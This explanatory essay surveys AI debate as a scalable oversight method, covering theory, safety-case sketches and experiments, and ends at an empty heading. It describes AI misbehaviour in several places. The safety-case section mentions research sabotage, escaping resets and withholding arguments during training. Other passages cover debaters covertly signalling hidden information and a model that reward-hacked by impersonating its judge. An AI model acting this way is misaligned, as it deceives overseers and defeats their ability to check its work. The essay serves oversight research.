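Complexity theory, which studies how much work problems require, gives a way to measure what the judge gains from a debate. Suppose the judge can do only quick checks, whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Let *H* be the judge's verdict on a yes-or-no question *q* after hearing the debaters' statements.

| Who speaks | The answer is yes if… | Class of problems |
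|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *H*(*q*) is yes | P |
| Alice | for some *x*, *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | for some *x*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is yes for every *y* | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| Both, for many rounds | Alice has a winning reply to whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

In the second row, Alice can prove that a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution by showing it to the judge. In the third, she needs a statement that survives every possible objection. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include counting primes and playing perfectly in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Computer scientists generally believe that many of these problems would take the judge far too long to solve alone.

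The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues therefore call the comparison an analogy.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. An honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against a liar who uses vastly more.

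Writing out the whole argument for people to check can take far too long. In theory, people could judge each step of a suitably expanded version of anything an AI system works out, because human judgement is itself a computation and one kind of computer can imitate another without an enormous slowdown. But if the expansion squares the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. A system might also have learned a shortcut during training whose full justification would be as long as its training data. The debaters would then have to skip most of the argument and examine only the part in dispute, as Alice and Bob did with the primes.

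### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob knew which of Alice's prime counts was false. If he hadn't, he could have picked a true one and lost. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem in *Debate update*, and they encountered it when people debated physics questions.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes that nobody is known to have found. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know it has factors. Alice nevertheless claims that it has none. She picks a number *X* and says there are no factors below *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again, and he has to guess again. He will almost certainly end up disputing a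 true statement.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed, because a judge might see that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. Other false arguments are harder to recognise. A dishonest debater can pick a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer and then defends the claim in the same way, with each step sounding like something an honest debater would say.

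Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 98 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, so an honest argument of the same length would look almost the same. The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are often long too. In two of the honest physics arguments, the debaters had written about 30 claims before they were halfway through.

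Barnes and Christiano had found remedies for other tricks. For example, if a debater uses a word ambiguously, the opponent can question a saved copy of that debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued. But they had no remedy for obfuscation, and concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few.

### Making the liar find the flaw

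*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what each debater has to do. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each is true, instead of having to find a false one. Alice must then choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge, and Alice earns rewards when she has correctly said which way Bob was wrong.

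Suppose Alice's false claim rests on ten steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and each step a probability of 90 per cent. He isn't contradicting himself, since he is sure that one of the ten is false. If Alice bets that some step deserves more than 90 per cent, she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains

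$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

Obfuscation no longer helps Alice, because she now has to know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare Bob to someone reviewing a tangled computer program, who may not be able to find the bug but can say that there probably is one and ask for more tests. They prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, on average, with a moderate amount of extra computation. The extra computation rises steeply with the number of pieces in each split, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few pieces at a time.

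The protocol must also let Alice win when she is right, which requires two further assumptions. She must know whether each smaller claim that might come up is true. Her argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some fairly small number *ρ*.

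| Argument | *ρ* | Greatest chance that the conclusion is wrong if each part has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, 66 out of 99 | about 4 | about 4% |
| Ten steps, all of which must be true | 10 | 10% |
| Most studies support a drug, 50 out of 99 | 50 | 50% |

In the last row, one bad study among the 50 would overturn the majority. An honest Alice who relied on such an argument could lose, because Bob could assign slightly low probabilities to all her claims and she couldn't show that any one of his probabilities was badly wrong. The protocol therefore guards against obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting honest arguments that are equally fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when each part depends on imprecise human judgement. Alice needs only one stable argument for her conclusion, but nobody knows how often one exists for the questions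 that matter most.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so any particular answer could still be wrong. Three of the researchers later found and corrected an error in the definition of stability used in an early version of the main theorem.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since found a simpler protocol with a guarantee for each individual question. Bob may either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose one of her claims to dispute. If Alice falsely says that most of 99 studies support a drug, and counts 66 that do, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a false claim. If the dispute has three levels like this, he has about a 1 in 64 chance of picking a false claim at every level, so about 300 debates would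 expose the lie 99 per cent of the time, whereas checking everything would mean judging nearly a million claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Further progress will require some knowledge of how people judge, such as where they tend to go wrong.

### When the judge is systematically wrong

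All these theorems rely on the judge at the last step. Irving and colleagues worried from the start about *belief bias*, people's tendency to accept an argument because they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a false claim that the judge believes, Bob may need premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't to refute it.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the human judge as a noisy *oracle*, a source that answers any question but is sometimes wrong. Asking again doesn't remove systematic errors, so Irving assumes that there aren't too many of them, although nobody knows where they are. If *x* is a question drawn from some collection *μ*, the assumption is

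$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[\text{the judge is wrong about }x\right]\leq\varepsilon.$$

Irving then lets Bob replace the judge's answers to some of the questions with any answers Bob likes, as long as those questions make up no more than a fraction *ε* of the collection. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors in any such set of questions, in which case the judge's real errors can't have decided the result.

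However, the bound may not apply to the questions that come up in debates. Suppose people answer 99 per cent of everyday questions correctly. Skilled debaters might steer almost every dispute towards the other 1 per cent, and the judge would be wrong nearly every time. Developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they can't determine from that alone how often people answer those questions correctly.

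Wei Dai asked how anyone could know what to set *ε* to, since for many questions there are no known correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that a team of experts with plenty of time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help developers estimate how often ordinary judges err. Otherwise, Irving suggested raising *ε* until the system stops making useful progress and then lowering it a little, but conceded that this "isn't amazing". It finds roughly the largest *ε* at which the system is still useful, and the judge's actual error rate could be higher than that. Using experts is better, but it can't reveal mistakes that they share with everyone else.

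Wei Dai also raised a problem that matters for blind spots. His example was about whether a computer program ever stops running, but the problem also applies to ethics. Suppose 1 in 1,000 questions in the collection are about harming insects, and *ε* is 1 in 100. Bob could then reject everything the judge says about insects, and Alice could never win on those questions, even if she was right and the judge was reliable. But if *ε* were much smaller, Bob couldn't protect the debate from a judge who was wrong about the whole subject.

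Commenting on a post about debate by the UK's AI Security Institute, Wei Dai wrote that debates may confront people with questions unlike any they have considered. People handle such questions by doing philosophy, which is slow and can easily go wrong. A reply from the institute's side compares human judgement to Newton's physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but useful elsewhere. Even if people can't follow an AI system's better theory, a debate might show them that their own theory doesn't apply to the question. They would then get no answer, which is better than a false one if they can wait. This is more plausible in physics, where scientists know the speeds and energies at which they have tested a theory, than in ethics, where nobody has a similar record of where moral judgement works.

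### Correct verdicts that still mislead

Even if the judge reaches the right verdict, the debate may leave the judge with other false beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often win in several ways, because it chooses which true statements to make and how to frame and order them. Suppose Alice argues, correctly, that a new model passed its safety tests. She could pick examples that also make its developer look unusually careful, and the judge might then trust the developer's next model too much. Bob would have no reason to object if that impression didn't affect the question under debate.

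Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical version of debate in which Alice reports a probability at each step and Bob can successfully challenge only fairly large errors. Alice can shift each report slightly to pass on information about something else without hurting her chances of winning. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose that Bob also look for small errors that persist across several rounds. This reduces how much Alice can pass on, but it gives the judge more work and addresses only the kind of signalling they studied.

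They were concerned with debaters that pursue a hidden aim. A debater with a sincere but false view could have a similar effect if that view influenced which true examples it found relevant, and nobody would find a false statement in the transcript.

### When both debaters share the mistake

Debate relies on Bob to attack Alice's errors, so it is weakest when he makes the same ones. Suppose both systems sincerely but mistakenly believe that harming insects doesn't matter. They may give the same answer and have little to debate. Even if Bob wanted to object, he would see no flaw to point out.

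Training offers some protection, because it rewards Bob for winning whether or not he believes what he argues. He may sometimes try an objection that he expects to fail. If Alice and Bob both thought 15 was prime, such an objection could lead the judge to check 15 and find that it is divisible by 3. Bob would win, and training would make him more likely to raise the objection again. But this works only if the judge can recognise the truth. If the judge also thinks that harming insects doesn't matter, the right objection loses, and training teaches both debaters to avoid it.

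The theorems don't rule this out. They define the correct answer as the one that follows from human judgements about all the relevant steps, including those that a real debate skips. If people would always accept a false premise, the conclusion drawn from it counts as correct under this definition. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge this limit. They want a way to learn whatever a model knows, and they are concerned about systems that know a plan is harmful and don't say so. A model that believes the plan is safe has no knowledge of the harm to reveal.

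Using debaters from different developers might help, since their errors overlap somewhat less. But Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be evenly matched, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob can't refute. The easiest way to match them is to use two copies of one model. KataGo also trained against itself, and neither side learned to exploit the rings that both misjudged. In Go, at least, the rules would have exposed the mistake if either side had happened to find it.

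### Knowledge that comes from experience

The comparison with complexity theory treats the AI systems as better at computing than the judge. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that the systems' advantage probably comes at least as much from facts they have learned about the world. If one kind of physical computer can always simulate another without an enormous slowdown, even a superhuman system probably can't solve the hardest cases of the problems that debate theory usually considers. When an AI system seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold did with protein shapes, it has probably learned what the cases that occur in nature are like.

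This makes it harder to narrow a dispute to one step. Suppose an AI system trained on ten million medical scans labels a faint shadow as cancer. If it relies on a simple statistic, such as how often similar shadows were cancerous, Alice and Bob can repeatedly halve the group of scans they are arguing about, as they did with the primes. But the system may rely on a pattern that it can't describe. Then no single scan would show whether it was right, and the judge would have to decide whether to trust what the system had learned. Barnes and Christiano had drawn a similar distinction between knowledge from reasoning and knowledge from data, and they expected debate to help mainly with the first.

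Earlier theorems describe what happens once both debaters play well, but Lechner and colleagues ask whether debaters could learn to do so. In their model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they see only the verdicts, never the right answers. In some cases, opposing debaters can never learn the truth this way, while debaters who cooperate by raising objections in good faith learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. This doesn't show that cooperation is generally better, because the model assumes that both debaters want the right answer, and two systems that wanted to deceive the judge could also cooperate to do that.

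A few wrong verdicts from the judge can also cause many more mistakes by the debaters. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any number *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best debaters make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least some fixed multiple of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge errs *k* times. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need cause only about *k* extra mistakes in the long run. The result concerns the worst cases, so real debates may be less sensitive to the judge's errors. Still, a judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time could train debaters who are wrong much more often.

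### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a developer's reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will not cause serious harm where people plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to base one on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, perhaps by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for about 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper. Its developers then reset the data centre. They don't ask the agent questions that call for value judgements. The argument depends on four claims, each with gaps.

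| Claim | Main gaps |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play well | A system might avoid trying some winning arguments so that training can't reinforce them, and nobody has a reliable way to rule this out |
| Debaters that play well are nearly always right | The arguments must be stable, and the judges must not make too many systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low while people use the agent | Developers must keep training it on new debates, and correct mistakes before they do serious harm |
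| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Sabotage must take many bad actions, and the agent must not escape or interfere with the resets |

The last claim allows for some mistakes. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and at most 1 in 1,000 is bad, it will take no more than about 10 bad ones. That is tolerable if serious sabotage would need 100, even if the agent chose the worst moments for them. It is not tolerable when a single wrong answer could be disastrous, such as one about whether to release a dangerous system.

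Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Researchers can compare judges' verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers. The protocol they had in mind, prover-estimator debate, also doesn't let Bob question saved copies of Alice, so she might use one word in different senses in different parts of her argument.

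One commenter on UK AISI's post doubts that the first gap is much easier to close than the whole problem of making AI systems safe. The commenter argues that a system would have to reveal everything it knows that people could verify, including things that training would almost never find by chance, such as a secret password. The commenter also asks whether even an ideal debate, in which people judged every possible argument and reply, would lead to the truth. Buhl and colleagues assume that it would for the research questions they consider, but they list ways the assumption could fail, including false claims that people find convincing however long the debate continues.

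## How well has debate worked in experiments?

To measure whether debate helps, researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single AI system that argues for one answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, to imitate approval training at its worst. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that chatbot users are in a similar position, since one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But a chatbot normally picks its own answer and is usually right more than half the time. Researchers call that version *open consultancy*, and it is harder for debate to beat.

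Early results depended mostly on whether the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, showed people an argument for each of two answers, and it didn't make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, found that adding counter-arguments didn't help either. Michael and colleagues then let only the debaters read the story and quote from it. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between people and 74 per cent after consultancy, but there was no difference when GPT-4 argued instead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used better AI debaters and a hidden text, and reported 76 per cent accuracy for AI judges and 88 per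 cent for people. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters helped too. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tried tasks without a hidden text. Debate still beat ordinary consultancy, but judges who answered the question alone sometimes did as well.

A judge who can't see a text learns something from almost any quotation. The early gains may therefore reflect debaters' skill at finding evidence more than judges' ability to tell good reasoning from bad. Three studies from 2026 tested debate without hidden texts.

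### People judging unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about subjects such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, and most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of about 100 words. One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic passenger planes in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

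Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. People who questioned a consultant instead became more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because guessing at random between the two statements would have raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50 per cent, more than half of the improvement. After debate, more than four in ten people still picked the false statement, and accuracy was only 9 points higher than in the consultancy group. When Carro and colleagues followed the debate with a question about a related claim, 58.4 per cent answered correctly, which was not clearly better than chance.

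Combining several people's judgements worked better. Carro and colleagues used the answers people had given after debates to calculate how small groups would have voted. Simple majority votes were right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent, and the latter was the best result for people in the study. Weighting can help here because confident people were right more often. Among people who had read debates, 61.3 per cent of all judgements were correct, compared with 75 per cent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. On a question where most people share a misconception, the most confident voters could easily be the most mistaken, and weighting would then reduce accuracy. Discussing the debate in groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0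 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it.

### AI judges

People can't read a debate about every answer a model gives during training, so AI models would have to judge most of the debates. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several models that score lower than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tests.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
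| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically clear. Gemma, a small model that can run on a laptop, ended up doing no better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too narrow nor too wide. That would fit Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close to the debaters, and Gemma, which may be too weak to assess what they wrote. It fits people less well, since their gap was presumably the widest. The study also didn't vary the gap deliberately. The models may also have had little room to improve, because most of them could already answer most of the questions correctly.

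The table also shows that someone who simply asked Gemini 3 Flash and believed its answer would have been right about 93 per cent of the time, far more often than the people who read a debate. Someone who defers like this will never catch the model's mistakes, but deference is a tougher comparison for debate than consultancy is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that every oversight method should have to beat it. In their preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, the model alone was right on 75 per cent of hard questions, compared with 69 per cent for people who chatted with it before answering and 73 per cent for people who also read its arguments for both answers. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

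### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also put AI judges on panels of three or seven. They used written instructions to give some members a true general belief about the subject and others a false one. The members read a debate, answered, discussed it together and answered again. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer during the discussion.

| Panel | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
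|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

On the uniform panels, outvoted judges were more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse, even though the judges who were right had started out more confident. Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus cut accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. On mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Adding more judges of the same kind did not reliably help, as one would expect from judges whose errors are closely correlated.

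These results are limited evidence about sincere error. The mistaken judges had been told what to believe, so they may have kept their views because they were following an instruction. Mixed panels may have done better because their members used different underlying models or because they had different invented backgrounds, such as age and occupation. Still, a developer who assembled a jury from copies of one model would have little reason to expect discussion to lead the jury to the truth.

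AI judges did better in another experiment with assigned beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and views on COVID-19 were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. So far, the results for AI judges vary a good deal with the model and with how researchers set up its beliefs.

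### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for some of this variation. In their version of debate, one copy of a strong model proposes a solution to a problem, and another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the solver defends its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

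Plain accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything, so Elasky and colleagues used a score that penalises this. For a given verdict, such as "correct", the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{hits}}{2\times\text{hits}+\text{false alarms}+\text{misses}},$$

and they averaged the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, it is 60 per cent accurate. But it scores 0.75 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", an average of only 0.375.

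The table gives the change in this average, in hundredths. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what others wrote.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
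| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. The debater could solve more problems than the judge in all five, so a stronger debater was not enough. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the bottom two pairings it wasn't, and the judge also did less checking of its own once it had a critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. They also found that the gain for the larger Qwen pair halved, to 7.3, when they gave the judge simpler instructions.

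Debate helped mostly by leading the judge to reject wrong solutions. The judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them and rarely rejected more of the right ones. In a programming task, for example, the critic might supply an input on which the code fails, and the judge can then trace the code on that input. Further rounds of argument didn't help. In the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

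A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and suggests that the judges' checking was less independent than it had seemed. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop probably reflects harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were largely "rubber stamping" the critic. On the mathematics problems, debate also beat consultancy for the gpt-oss pair, by 0.75 to 0.68. But the judge scored 0.75 when it saw the solution with no explanation, so debate had only undone the harm done by the solver's advocacy.

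Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, raised two objections in the comments. He worried that the scoring might favour debate, because a judge who hears only one side says yes more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which still showed gains of 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three successful pairings. Michael also thought that a critic who can agree with the solver is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to a debater. That seems right as a matter of definition, and it limits what we can conclude from the study about debate in the original sense, where the two sides compete. An easily obtained second opinion that catches errors would still be useful.

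### Training with a critic

Debate is meant as a training method, so better verdicts are useful only if they help train better models. The hard part is *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task well. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic reduces it. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is approval training with an AI judge in place of human raters.

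The researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. A fixed copy of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as the judge. In the baseline, the model (Alice) wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic (Bob), who wrote a short attack on the solution before the judge voted. Bob's reward was the share of votes against Alice. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

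Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak, and the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same. The peaks were close, at 72.6 per cent without Bob and 74.7 per cent with him. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that and training without Bob.

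The levelling off matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. But debate training used a learning rate a quarter as high, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking.

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging, because he often conceded early in training that a solution was right but later rarely did, even when instructed to be honest. In preliminary runs without a length limit, he won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, and Alice's accuracy fell sharply. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his critiques to 150 words or fewer, which may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare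 the ideal Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are willing to let him lie, because developers would keep only Alice's solutions. But they admit that Bob's demands in capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws fall short of that ideal.

One side experiment suggests that the judge was the weak point. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately when Kenton and colleagues trained him on the correct answers, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too erratic and too hard to change for Bob to learn much from them. An AI system that knows the correct answer may therefore still fail to convince a weaker judge of it.

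Other training experiments disagree on the details. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by having a model write many solutions and critiques and keeping the ones that served each side best. Adding a critic improved accuracy on programming problems, but choosing the most effective critiques added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that didn't train alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main analysis, and its critics may matter more under heavier training. The evidence on rebuttals is just as mixed. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, rebuttals helped only after the researchers had deliberately weakened the judge. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, they helped with code and puzzles but hurt with formal proofs. In an early test of the prover-estimator protocol, Guan and Hou used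 it to train language models on questions about long texts. They reported in *When Debate Fails* that it failed, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

### When both debaters believe the same falsehood

All three main 2026 studies used questions with known answers, since nobody could have scored the judges otherwise. Most of the gaps in ability between judges and debaters were modest. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about 66 per cent of the mathematics problems by itself, and Alice started slightly below that. Carro and colleagues' human judges were much further behind the debaters, but mainly in knowledge of particular facts, and the questions needed little reasoning. None of these experiments resembles a case where a person judges an argument that uses concepts no human has.

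These debates were also limited because at least one debater usually knew the right answer. Claude Opus 4.5 probably knew that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, so one copy defended a statement it believed and the other had to argue against what it knew. The experiment therefore tested whether debaters could convince a judge of a truth they already knew. If both debaters sincerely believe the same error, the one defending the truth has to argue against its own beliefs.

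In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 on which every model gave a stable answer. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question. All four won more often when they defended what they had said they believed. This supports the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it also suggests that a model defending a sincere but false belief may have an advantage. The evidence is mixed, however, because another model that compared single arguments preferred those written against the writer's own beliefs, and rated them clearer. The AI judge also chose the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, whichever model argued for it, so its own opinions probably decided many of the debates.

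Elasky and colleagues' data suggest that models can share errors. Their critics' mistakes were mostly endorsements of bad solutions, and only occasionally invented flaws in good ones. The solver, critic and judge all came from one family of models, and the researchers say the judge's failures may be highly correlated with the critic's. They say they will try judges from other families.

Researchers could study this directly by holding debates only on questions that both debaters get wrong. They would first ask each model the question several times in neutral wording, to rule out guesses, and then assign one of them to argue for the correct answer. Comparing those debates with ones in which only one debater is mistaken would show how much debate relies on a debater knowing the truth. Natural errors of this kind may be too few or too varied to study well, in which case researchers could train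 both debaters on invented documents that all assert the same falsehood. But a planted belief may be shallower than a natural one, as it was in Mallen and colleagues' models, which often still represented the right answer internally.

Debate could be tested on an error that arose naturally in a Go program far stronger than the judge. Two debaters could use the 2022 version of KataGo to argue over who is winning a position with an endangered ring of stones, each showing a line of play to a beginner acting as judge. Earlier attacks have shown that the ring can be captured, but KataGo would rate it as safe, so the debater assigned the true answer would have to try moves that looked pointless. If training for debate never led that debater to show the capture, the beginner would side with the wrong debater, on a position that a well-coached amateur could win.

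## Can oversight be extended step by step beyond human ability?

A person who can't judge an AI system's work alone may be able to judge it with help from a weaker system that people already trust. Together they could train a somewhat stronger system, which would then help people judge the next one. Debate works similarly within a single question, because each round moves the dispute to a smaller question. Repeating this training over many generations of systems could take oversight far beyond unaided human ability, but only if hard questions split into easier ones and errors stay small along the way.

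### Learning from a team

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training method called *iterated amplification*. It starts with a person and an untrained model, and repeats four steps:

1. The person receives a question and thinks of a sub-question that would help answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the sub-question. The person may ask several more before answering the original question.
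3. The model trains on the answers that the person and the copies produced together, until it can give similar answers alone.
4. The person starts again with copies of the improved model.

At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can split slightly harder questions into ones the model can handle. In each round, the person and several copies of the model need to do only a little better together than a single copy does alone. If every question splits into five, ten levels of splitting produce nearly ten million small questions, so the final model might do the work of a team too large for anyone to assemble.

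Christiano and colleagues imagine a person comparing two designs for a city's transit system, when either would take ten years to show results. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. Helpers could split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption. Somebody still has to weigh cost against usefulness, and the researchers hope the model will learn such value judgements from how people combine the answers.

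They tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 10, and then where an item in that position goes after 10 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a short program did the splitting instead of a person, and Christiano and colleagues say the results provide no evidence about whether people can split real-world tasks. Accuracy also fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each right answer depended on several right answers at the level below.

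### Helpers that evaluate

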